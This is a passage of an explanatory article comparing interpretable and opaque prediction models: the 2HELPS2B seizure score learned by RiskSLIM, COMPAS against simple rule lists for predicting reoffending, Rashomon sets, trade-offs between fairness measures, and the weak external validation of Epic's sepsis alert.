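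Trying every possible score is out of the question. There are more than 8 trillion ways to choose six of 24 variables and give each a nonzero whole number between −10 and 10. RiskSLIM combines two older techniques, cutting planes and branch and bound, to avoid most of that work:

1. Picture the logistic loss as a surface above all possible sets of points. The surface is shaped like a bowl, so a flat plane that touches it at one place lies below it everywhere else. Each such plane is a "cut", and calculating one takes a single pass through the patient records.
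2. Put several cuts together. The highest cut at each location forms a faceted surface underneath the bowl.
3. Ignore the whole-number rule for a moment and find the set of points with the lowest value on the faceted surface, including the penalty for length. This is quick, since the surface consists of flat pieces.
4. If the answer contains a fraction, say 1.4 points for an item, split the search into two branches. One allows at most 1 point for that item and the other at least 2.
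5. If the answer has only whole numbers, calculate its true loss, keep it if it is the best so far, and add a new cut at that place.
6. Discard every branch whose lowest value on the faceted surface is no better than the best score found. The true loss can only be higher than the facets, so a better score cannot be hiding there. Stop when no branch is left.

The older cutting-plane method solves the whole-number problem completely each time it adds a cut. In a test on 50,000 simulated cases with 20 features, it stalled at the 86th round and still had a poor score after six hours. The combined method found a score within 10 percent of the optimum in 9 minutes and the optimal one in just under four hours.

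When the search finishes, it has proved that no permitted score has a better combination of loss and length on the training data, though the proof does not extend to new patients. If the result is disappointing, the researchers know that their limits are too strict and that a longer search wouldn't help.

### Predicted and observed risk

In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients from five American hospitals and one in Brussels. The AUC was 0.804, close to the 0.819 from the development study. The calibration error, measured as the root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed risk across the scores, was 4.0 percent, compared with 2.7 percent in development.

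| Score | Predicted risk | Observed, development | Observed, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |

These results are good, particularly because the risk at each score barely changed even though 22 percent of patients in the validation group had a seizure, compared with about 13 percent in the development data. The researchers had decided in advance to count an error below 5 percent as success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the error ran from 2.8 to 6.2 percent, so the true error could be somewhat above their limit.

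The largest consistent gap is at a score of 2, where both groups had a seizure rate of 34 percent and the formula gives 27 percent. In the formula, every point multiplies the odds by the same amount, which does not quite match real patients. A hospital could print the observed rates on the card instead. The figures for high scores are less certain because only 125 of the development recordings scored 4 or more.

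The researchers calculated these scores from whole recordings, so some of the warning signs may have appeared during or after a seizure, too late to help a doctor predict it. They therefore repeated the test using only the first hour of EEG and left out patients who had a seizure in that hour. The calibration error was 4.2 percent, almost the same as before.

The same neurologists had earlier examined whether a more complex model would predict better. In *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*, Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) trained three methods on 4,629 recordings and tested them on 3,087 others. The methods were a neural network, elastic net (a regression that shrinks its weights to avoid fitting noise) and RiskSLIM. RiskSLIM produced the same six items, points and constant as in 2017.

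| | Neural network | Elastic net | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Calibration error | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Patients rated below 5% risk | 38% | 31% | 43% |
| Share of these without a seizure | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The score ranked patients slightly worse than both other models, a statistically significant difference (P < 0.001). But it identified the most low-risk patients, which matters more to a hospital that wants to free up machines. More than two thirds of the recordings came from the original 2017 data, which makes it less surprising that RiskSLIM found the same score again. The neural network also received the same human-coded findings as the score, so the study cannot show what a network could learn from the raw brain waves.

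### From points to hours

A doctor who knows that a patient's seizure risk is 12 percent still has to decide when to take the electrodes off. To work out when, Struck and colleagues used the 1,407 validation patients for whom they knew when the first seizure began, and again left out those with a seizure in the first hour. They estimated how the remaining risk of a seizure within 72 hours declined as a recording went on without one, and looked for when it fell below 5 percent.

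Patients with a score of 0 were below that level after the first hour. Those with 1 point needed 10 hours, and those with 2 or more needed 19. The researchers rounded these up to common recording lengths.

| Score after one hour | Patients | Seizure within 72 hours | Recommended EEG | Risk of a missed seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
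| 2 or more | 310 | 26.6% | At least 24 hours | 3.1% |

The woman with 3 points would stay on EEG for at least 24 hours. If the reader had missed her spikes, she would have 2 points and the same recommendation. If the twitching had also gone unrecorded, she would have 1 point and might come off EEG after 12 hours. The rule partly protects against such omissions by extending monitoring to at least 24 hours if the score rises to 2 or more during the first 12. If she has any seizures, monitoring continues for at least 24 hours after the last one.

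The paper calls the figures in the last column false-negative rates, but they are shares of all the patients in each group, and the share of seizures missed is much larger. About 170 patients in the table had their first seizure after the first hour. If every recording had stopped at the minimum time, roughly 50 of them would have been off the monitor before that seizure, although the rule for rising scores would have caught some.

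The 5 percent limit implies that missing a seizure is 19 times as bad as continuing to monitor someone who will not have one. With a limit of 2 percent, the ratio would be 49, and the recommended times would be 3.3 hours for a score of 0, 29 hours for a score of 1 and 30.3 hours for higher scores. The lower limit hardly changes the time for a score of 0 but more than doubles it for a score of 1. The estimate is least certain for patients with 2 or more points, whose 3.1 percent has an interval of 0.3 to 8.6 percent. Many of them need longer monitoring anyway because doctors are trying out treatments.

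The data came from existing medical records, and the researchers counted anything the records did not mention as absent. This would make some scores too low, which may partly explain why observed risk exceeded predicted risk at every score from 1 upwards. The study also covered only patients whose doctors had ordered an EEG lasting at least 12 hours, so the risks may not apply to patients doctors are less worried about.

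Adding up the points takes seconds, but scoring five of the six items requires someone who can tell a lateralized periodic discharge from a harmless artefact. Struck and colleagues cite evidence that EEG readers agree well when they use the standard vocabulary, and they urge hospitals to train their readers in it before adopting the score. A bedside doctor can check the addition and the patient's history, but depends on a specialist's reading for the other five items.

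### What hospitals did with it

*Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, an enthusiastic early article by Kingery, describes a year of use at two hospitals. It was published by Duke University, where Rudin worked. The article reports that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6 percent, nearly three times as many patients could have EEG, and the hospitals saved $6.1 million. Both hospitals had helped to develop or validate the score, and the article does not compare them with similar hospitals over the same year.

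A more recent study found a smaller change. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Texas hospital system added a template to its EEG reports that stated the score, the risk and the recommended duration. Among patients with 2 points or fewer, average monitoring time fell by 22.5 percent, short of the 30 percent target. For patients with a score of 0, monitoring time fell from 22.4 to 16.4 hours, although the recommendation was one hour. For those with a score of 1, it fell from 27.6 to 22 hours, although the recommendation was 12.

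The study was small, with 14 patients at score 0 before the change and 16 after it, and a before-and-after design cannot exclude other causes. Some of the longest recordings were of patients with brain damage after cardiac arrest, whose doctors probably wanted the EEG for a prognosis, which the 2HELPS2B rule was never meant to provide. But the pattern suggests doctors treated the recommendation as one consideration among several.

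The score also separated the Texas patients more cleanly than its published risks predict. After the change, 101 patients had 2 points or fewer. At the published risks, about 16 of them should have had a seizure, but none did. All 18 adults who had a seizure scored above 2, with an average of 5. This is hard to believe for a score in which 3 points mean a 50% risk. Some EEG readers may have assigned the points after seeing the seizure, or the patients may have differed from those in earlier studies.

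Other researchers have tried to make the recording itself easier to get. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* summarizes a 2024 study of 240 patients that used a rapid EEG device. Non-specialists can fit the device in about five minutes, but experts still read the recordings. The score had an AUC of 0.85 on the rapid device and 0.89 on conventional EEG, which was not a statistically significant difference. Of the patients who scored 0 on the rapid device, 2.1 percent had a seizure in the next 72 hours.

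Software might eventually do that reading. *From Annotation to Prediction*, a 2026 paper, describes a neural network called SCORE-AI that sorts routine EEGs into normal and several abnormal types about as well as experts. The paper also notes that much research on automated reading relies on small datasets and lacks external validation. If software supplied the items for 2HELPS2B, the addition would still be transparent, but five of the six inputs would come from an opaque model, and the calibration would need to be tested again.

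The score now has other uses. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* applies it to routine EEGs, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* relates it to recovery and death in hospital. The published percentages are risks of seizure, so they don't apply directly to recovery or death.

### Learning a score for the decision itself

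RiskSLIM improves probabilities everywhere on the scale, even where no decision depends on them. If a patient goes on to have a seizure, raising her predicted risk from 50 to 73 percent lowers the logistic loss, but she stays on EEG for at least 24 hours in either case. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, propose to choose the points by their effect on decisions. The user names several thresholds p_1 to p_M in advance, and the algorithm maximizes

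Σ w_i × NB(p_i) − C0 × (number of items)

where NB(p_i) is the net benefit at threshold p_i and w_i is the weight that the user gives to that threshold. The algorithm learns whole-number points for the items, as RiskSLIM does, and also a separate cut-off in points for each threshold. Everyone whose total lies between two cut-offs gets the same risk. A further step sets these risks to match the observed frequencies, which guarantees calibration on the training data only.

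Chi and Birbil tested the method on eight public datasets and on credit records of 150,000 borrowers. They report that it performed as well as or better than RiskSLIM, ordinary regression and decision trees. For large datasets, where an exact search takes too long, they use simulated annealing, a randomized search, so they cannot prove that the resulting score is the best one.

The method suits a hospital that knows its thresholds and expects to keep them. In the first-hour seizure data, the better policy depends on the threshold. Suppose the only decision is whether to continue EEG after the first hour. At a threshold of 5 percent, continuing only for patients with at least one point has a net benefit of 0.076, compared with 0.068 for continuing for all patients. At a threshold of 2 percent, continuing for all patients is better, with a net benefit of 0.097 compared with 0.092 for using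 the score.

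## Predicting reoffending with a secret score or a short rule

American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that courts had used it to assess more than one million people since 1998. The company that sells COMPAS keeps the formula secret, so a defendant cannot recalculate his score the way anyone with the published card can recalculate a patient's seizure score.

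*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the core version, in which a defendant answers 137 questions after an arrest, including whether his parents were ever in jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. One model predicts violent reoffending and another predicts reoffending of any kind. Each gives a score from 1 to 10, which the system labels "Low" up to 4, "Medium" from 5 to 7 and "High" from 8. The scores are deciles, or ranks relative to other people, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent risk.

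COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, not because it is complicated. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that its documentation describes a model people could follow if the company published it. Outsiders have to infer the details from the scores, as *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), by Rudin, Wang and Coker, does for age. The documentation implies that each extra year changes the raw score by the same amount. Age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that lower the score, so the lowest score at each age should belong to someone with no record before the current arrest. If the documentation is right, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. In data from Broward County, Florida, they seem to form a curve. The paper presents this as a conjecture because the researchers could not see the formula.

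Secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take it into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries and a score needs 130, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99^130). Many of these errors won't change the score, but a defendant can't tell whether his did without seeing the calculation.

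### A rule with three conditions

ProPublica, an American news organization, published COMPAS scores and later arrest records from Broward County, and researchers have since used them to compare COMPAS with simpler models. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS, which learned the following rule for predicting an arrest within two years:

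1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The user starts at the top and stops at the first line that applies. A 22-year-old gets "no arrest" with one prior offence and "arrest" with two. Possible objections are also easy to see: a man with no record goes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday, and the first line treats men and women differently.

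Angelino and colleagues found that rules like this were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data and as accurate as random forests, which average hundreds of decision trees. Rudin adds that the rule and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule, like C0 in RiskSLIM. At 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1 percent of the predictions to be worth adding. Even a modest search is large. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 9 billion ordered lists of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them because of a simple fact about lists. Once the first few rules have classified some people wrongly, later rules cannot correct those mistakes, since nobody reaches a later rule after an earlier one has applied. The mistakes of the opening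 rules, plus their price, are therefore a lower bound for every list that begins with them.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants and λ is 0.01. The best list so far has three rules and 320 mistakes, so it scores 0.320 + 0.030 = 0.350. The algorithm now tries a pair of opening rules that already make 335 mistakes. Their bound is 0.335 + 0.020 = 0.355, which is worse than 0.350, so the algorithm discards the pair and every longer list that starts with it. If the pair had made 325 mistakes, the bound would be 0.345. The pair alone might still score below 0.350, but any extension would score at least 0.355, so the algorithm would only need to check the two-rule list.

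Other results shorten the search further. Every rule in the best list must apply to at least a share λ of the people, because a rule that applies to fewer can't correct enough mistakes to offset the penalty for adding it. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, the algorithm needs to extend only the more accurate one. When the search ends, the algorithm has evaluated or ruled out every possible list, and this is the certificate of optimality. The search took less than a minute on the Broward data.

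Like RiskSLIM's proof, the certificate covers only the training data and the candidate conditions that the researchers supplied. It also depends on CORELS counting false alarms and misses equally, which amounts to a probability threshold of 50 percent. A judge who weighs these errors differently would need another rule. Angelino and colleagues warn against using these models to make policy, partly because the models leave out the harm that errors cause. Unlike the integer scores used for seizures, the rule doesn't give a probability.

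### Two variables and 400 strangers

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with untrained people and with an even simpler model, a linear formula that used only the defendant's age and number of prior convictions. The formula predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS did with its 137 features.

For the human comparison, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Neither figure is impressive, since someone who always answered "no" would have been right 52 percent of the time (about 48 percent of the defendants in this task reoffended).

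The comparison gives the simple models a slight advantage because researchers fitted them to Broward County records, whereas COMPAS was built years before these arrests and for use in many places. A version of COMPAS refitted to the county might do better. Even so, a court that pays for a tool using 137 answers would expect it to predict better than a model using two, and COMPAS only matched that model.

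The claim about people has held up less well than the claim about the formula. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, published a rejoinder disputing the study's implications for COMPAS and for statistical prediction in general. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). They got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but in three other datasets the algorithms were more accurate than the people.

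One reason seems to be feedback. The original participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, and the algorithms' lead was larger when participants did not get this feedback. The base rate probably matters too. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* also considers an outcome with a base rate of 11 percent. A person who answers "yes" half the time does reasonably well when 48 percent reoffend, but when only 11 percent do, at least 39 of every 50 "yes" answers must be wrong.

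These results are a reason to use a statistical tool, but not a reason to prefer a complicated one. The two-variable formula is also a statistical tool, and Lin and colleagues' findings are compatible with it predicting as well as COMPAS.

### Many models that are nearly as good as the best

It may seem suspicious that a rule list, a two-variable formula and a 137-question survey all perform about equally well. One explanation is that many different models fit this kind of data almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of them:

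Rashomon set = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. L(f) is the loss of model f, for example the share of people it misclassifies. The model with the lowest loss is f*, and ε is the tolerance. If the best tree misclassifies 32 percent of people and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 33 percent. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

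Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that the set can exceed a trillion trees with only ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row. They define the tolerance as a percentage of the best loss.

Noise in the outcome makes such near-ties more common. Suppose a detailed model and a simple rule disagree about one defendant in ten, and 55 percent of the people in this group will reoffend. The detailed model predicts "yes" for all of them and is wrong for 45 percent, while the simple rule predicts "no" and is wrong for 55 percent. Across all defendants, the simple rule's error rate is higher by only 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.45), or one percentage point. If everybody in the group reoffended, the gap would be ten points. In general, if one model predicts "yes" and the other "no" for a share m of people, of whom a share q reoffend,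 their error rates differ by m × |2q − 1|. The closer q is to one half, the more information a simple rule can ignore and still be almost as accurate as the best model.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a more general version of the argument:

1. When people with identical records have different outcomes, a model's measured loss varies more from sample to sample.
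2. Complex models then fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new people.
3. The analyst responds by restricting the search to less complex models. Among these, a larger share perform about equally well.
4. A large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. If every curve close to a wiggly curve predicts about equally well, some of those neighbouring curves will be smoother.

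The argument makes a good simple model likely but does not guarantee one for any particular dataset. Its last step holds only if simple models can approximate the complex ones. Rudin gives the example that a straight line cannot reproduce how the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Her "simple" models include additive curves and optimized trees. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because he was thinking only of linear models and poorly optimized trees.

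### Rudin's case and the replies to it

Rudin's case against opaque models in high-stakes decisions depends on this claim about accuracy. If an interpretable model predicts equally well, the opaque one has no advantage to offset its unfaithful explanations and hidden errors. She proposes forbidding opaque models for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

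She also argues that a readable model can be more accurate. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Engineers who could read the models found problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. This is one researcher's experience, but it resembles what Caruana's group found with the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia data.

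Images and text are the clearest exception. Rudin accepts that large neural networks dominate both, and her theory explains why. Whether a photograph contains a chair is a fixed fact, so the label has almost no noise and the Rashomon set may be small. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and she reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they came from. However, such a classifier still learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see which two bird heads it matched but not necessarily why it rated them as similar.

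Another objection is that simple models miss interactions in large datasets. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, tested this on more than 160,000 Swiss jobseekers a year. The models used 57 features from administrative records to predict who would draw unemployment benefits in each of the first 12 months, as about a fifth did. He trained each model on one year and tested it on the next, as an agency would have to, and set the 2019 data aside until all other work was finished.

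| Test year | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Random forest (opaque) | XGBoost (opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.752 | 0.768 | 0.757 | 0.775 |
| 2016 | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.756 | 0.774 |
| 2017 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| 2018 | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| 2019 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

The figures are AUCs. XGBoost, a fast version of boosted trees, had the highest AUC every year. The explainable boosting machine, the additive model from the pneumonia case, trailed it by 0.003 to 0.009, which means it ranked three to nine fewer pairs correctly in every 1,000. Räz concludes that Rudin is not entirely right to call the trade-off a myth. That seems fair, since the gap is small but XGBoost led all five times. But the additive model also beat the random forest, which several employment agencies use, so an agency can choose an opaque model and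 get worse predictions than an interpretable one would give.

Interactions account for part of the gap. Räz found that the additive model improved as he allowed more pair terms, but he limited them to 30 so that people could still read the model. Cutting it to the five most important features and a few pairs lowered performance more, giving an AUC just below 0.74 in 2015, compared with 0.768 for the full model. Some records may contain information entered after the outcome was partly known. Räz expects this to inflate all the models' results without changing their ranking.

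Companies that charge for each prediction have a reason to keep their models secret, because they cannot easily sell a rule that fits on an index card. Without profits, they may not develop a model at all. Rudin concedes that her stricter proposal could drive companies away if lawmakers applied it too broadly. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. This looks workable for reoffending, where models need few inputs and academics have already built free alternatives, but less so where a company has to collect expensive data. Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement. Her answer doesn't fully apply to COMPAS, because a defendant could keep the same friends and learn to answer questions about them differently.

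Simple models can also be expensive to build because they require people who know both the field and the methods, and Rudin admits that many organizations have nobody with the training. Computing is rarely the problem, since Räz's additive models took about 20 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, compared with a few minutes for XGBoost. Rudin's view that the expense is small compared with the harm of a flawed model is persuasive when the model will affect thousands of defendants, but a small county might still have to use one built elsewhere.

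### Choosing among equally good models

The Rashomon argument also creates a problem for Rudin's side. If many models are equally good, somebody has to choose one, and the choice may decide what happens to a particular defendant. Two rules that each classify 65 percent of people correctly can disagree on up to 70 percent of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. Real models agree much more than this, but researchers studying reoffending have found similar models that give the same person conflicting predictions.

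Opaque models have this problem too. A neural network trained twice on the same data may treat the same defendant differently each time, and usually nobody checks. For decision trees, recent algorithms let an agency examine the alternatives. Arslan and colleagues' method lists near-optimal trees from best to worst, up to 100 times faster than earlier methods. The agency can stop after the first few thousand and look among them for a tree that is fairer or leaves out an objectionable input.

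Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, do something similar for trees that put the highest-risk groups near the top, so a user reaches the most urgent cases after the fewest questions. They argue that experts can find an acceptable model faster by looking through a whole set than by criticizing one model at a time and waiting for a replacement. In their tests, the trees matched or outperformed other interpretable models.

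An agency can defend a choice of this kind more easily if it states its reasons before it looks at individual cases. It could also flag people for whom the near-best models disagree and have an official review their cases more closely. The data do not support a firm prediction for these people, and a single score would not show that.

### Equal predictive value and unequal errors

An agency might prefer one good model to another because it is fairer, but fairness can be measured in more than one way. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and White defendants. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely to have been rated higher-risk as White defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, White defendants had been rated low-risk almost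 twice as often as Black defendants. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores had the same predictive value for both groups. Among people rated high-risk, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend.

Both sides could be right. Chouldechova (2016) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score with equal predictive value across groups produces unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

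Let p be a group's base rate and N its size. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The group has N × p reoffenders, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of true positives is N × p × (1 − FNR).
2. A share PPV of the flagged people reoffend, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive.
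3. Dividing the false positives by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

Putting these together, N cancels and

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In the Broward data used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. The table applies these base rates to two groups of 1,000 people, using an invented score with a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent in both groups.

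| | Group A (51% reoffend) | Group B (39% reoffend) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Of these, flagged | 306 | 234 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Of these, flagged | 204 | 156 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% |

A judge who looks only at flagged people sees no difference between the groups, but among people who will not reoffend, 42 percent in group A are wrongly flagged, compared with 26 percent in group B.

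Closing the gap in false positive rates would open a gap in another measure. If the score flagged 42 percent of the non-reoffenders in group B as well, its PPV there would fall to 48 percent, and "high risk" would mean something different for each group. If it kept the PPV at 60 percent and lowered group A's false positive rate to 26 percent, it would miss 63 percent of group A's reoffenders instead of 40 percent. The PPV, false positive rate and miss rate can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal, the score never flags a non-reoffender, or it flags nobody.

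This applies to any yes-or-no rule, so replacing COMPAS with CORELS would not avoid the conflict. Which measure should come first depends partly on the consequence of a flag. If a flag leads to a longer sentence, unequal false positive rates mean that more people in one group are punished for crimes they would not have committed. If it leads to an offer of help, missed cases may matter more. In the Swiss study, Räz started with a threshold that found 80 percent of the long-term unemployed but produced more false positives among older jobseekers. After he adjusted the thresholds to equalize false positive rates across three age groups, the model found only 66 percent.

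ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race because, in a linear model of the scores, race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that ProPublica confused its model of the scores with the formula that produced them. If age has a nonlinear effect on the scores and the racial groups differ in age, a linear model makes errors that race can partly predict. COMPAS may therefore not use race, except through inputs that correlate with it. Publishing the formula would settle whether race is an input. The unequal error rates can be found without the formula, by comparing the scores with outcomes.

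### When to prefer the simple score, and how to check

The evidence supports a simple score when the data have a moderate number of meaningful features, such as age and prior convictions, and the outcome is too noisy for any model to predict well. Reoffending and long-term unemployment both meet these conditions. The case for a simple score is stronger if the people affected can check the inputs, and if the decision-maker often knows something the model leaves out. It is weaker for images and text, and wherever a complex model remains more accurate by enough to change many decisions.

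An agency does not have to take either side's word for this. With a few years of records it can run its own comparison:

1. Choose the outcome, the action and the threshold. Before seeing any results, decide how much performance a simpler model may give up.
2. Sort the records by date. Train each model on one year, test it on the next, and keep the latest year for a final check.
3. Fit a short rule list or integer score, a logistic regression, an additive model and boosted trees, with similar effort on each. If the agency already buys a secret score, include its stored outputs.
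4. For each test year, compare the AUC, the calibration and the net benefit at the chosen threshold. Calculate the PPV, FPR and FNR separately for each group that matters.
5. Count how many people would get a different decision from another model that performs about equally well.
6. Use the simplest model that stays within the agreed margin in every year, including the last.

The comparison depends on the quality of the recorded outcomes. Arrest records may reflect where police patrol, and people held in jail have no chance to reoffend, so their outcomes are missing. The comparison also cannot establish that decisions will improve. Räz describes an earlier randomized trial of a profiling tool in 21 Swiss employment offices, which found no significant effect on later employment and little acceptance among caseworkers.

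Testing over several years matters because a model can pass in one year and fail in others. With an agreed margin of 0.01 in AUC, the Swiss additive model would have passed in all five years. Logistic regression would have failed from 2015 to 2018, by more than twice the margin, and passed in 2019 for reasons that Räz could not identify, so an agency that had looked only at 2019 would have chosen it.

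## A hospital sepsis alert that failed outside validation

Räz tested his jobseeker models on five separate years of data without putting any of them into use. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before it had a large independent test. Epic Systems makes software for electronic health records, and TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* puts the company's share of the American acute care market at 42 percent in 2024. The model runs inside these records and repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen.

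Version 1 was a logistic regression trained on data from three health systems. Like COMPAS, it was opaque only because its owner kept it secret. Its inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures, and its output was a whole-number score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes this score as the estimated probability of sepsis. One author worked for Epic. In 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals, the model had an AUC of 0.73. But the score reached the threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis.

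### The Michigan test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, testing it unchanged on patients whose data had not been used to build it. They studied 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted patients as septic if they met either a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a combination of diagnosis codes, signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The hospital's alert threshold was 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

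| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also gives a negative predictive value of 95 percent, but 93 percent of all patients were free of sepsis, so a patient without an alert was only slightly less likely than average to have it. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers also judged the calibration poor.

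The burden on staff depends on how they respond to alerts. If they examined each patient once, at the first alert, they would examine about eight patients for each case of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that they would need 109 evaluations per case if they responded to every high score to find patients who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. Even these figures overstate the alert's benefit, because doctors had already given most of the 843 correctly flagged patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not received them in time, so the alert might have sped up treatment in one of every 38 flagged stays.

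Epic disputed the findings, partly over the definition of sepsis, which Epic had based on billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone define sepsis imprecisely and don't capture the definition that matters to patients. The definition makes a large difference. In Colorado, where Bennett and colleagues also used codes, 18 percent of stays involved sepsis and 44 percent of flagged patients had it. In Michigan the figures were 7 and 12 percent. The hospitals and thresholds also differed, but no single set of probabilities could be calibrated to both definitions.

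Singh asked people not to mock Epic over the result. He argued that a company that both builds models and controls the software they run in should face more scrutiny.

### Scores that rise after the doctor has acted

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so its score jumps at 2:15. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who later checks the records will count this as a correct prediction made 45 minutes in advance, although the doctor learned nothing from it. This is a form of label leakage, in which the inputs contain information that exists only because somebody already suspects the outcome.

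Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much version 1 depended on such information in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 Michigan stays, 3,766 with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs of suspicion. In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

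| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

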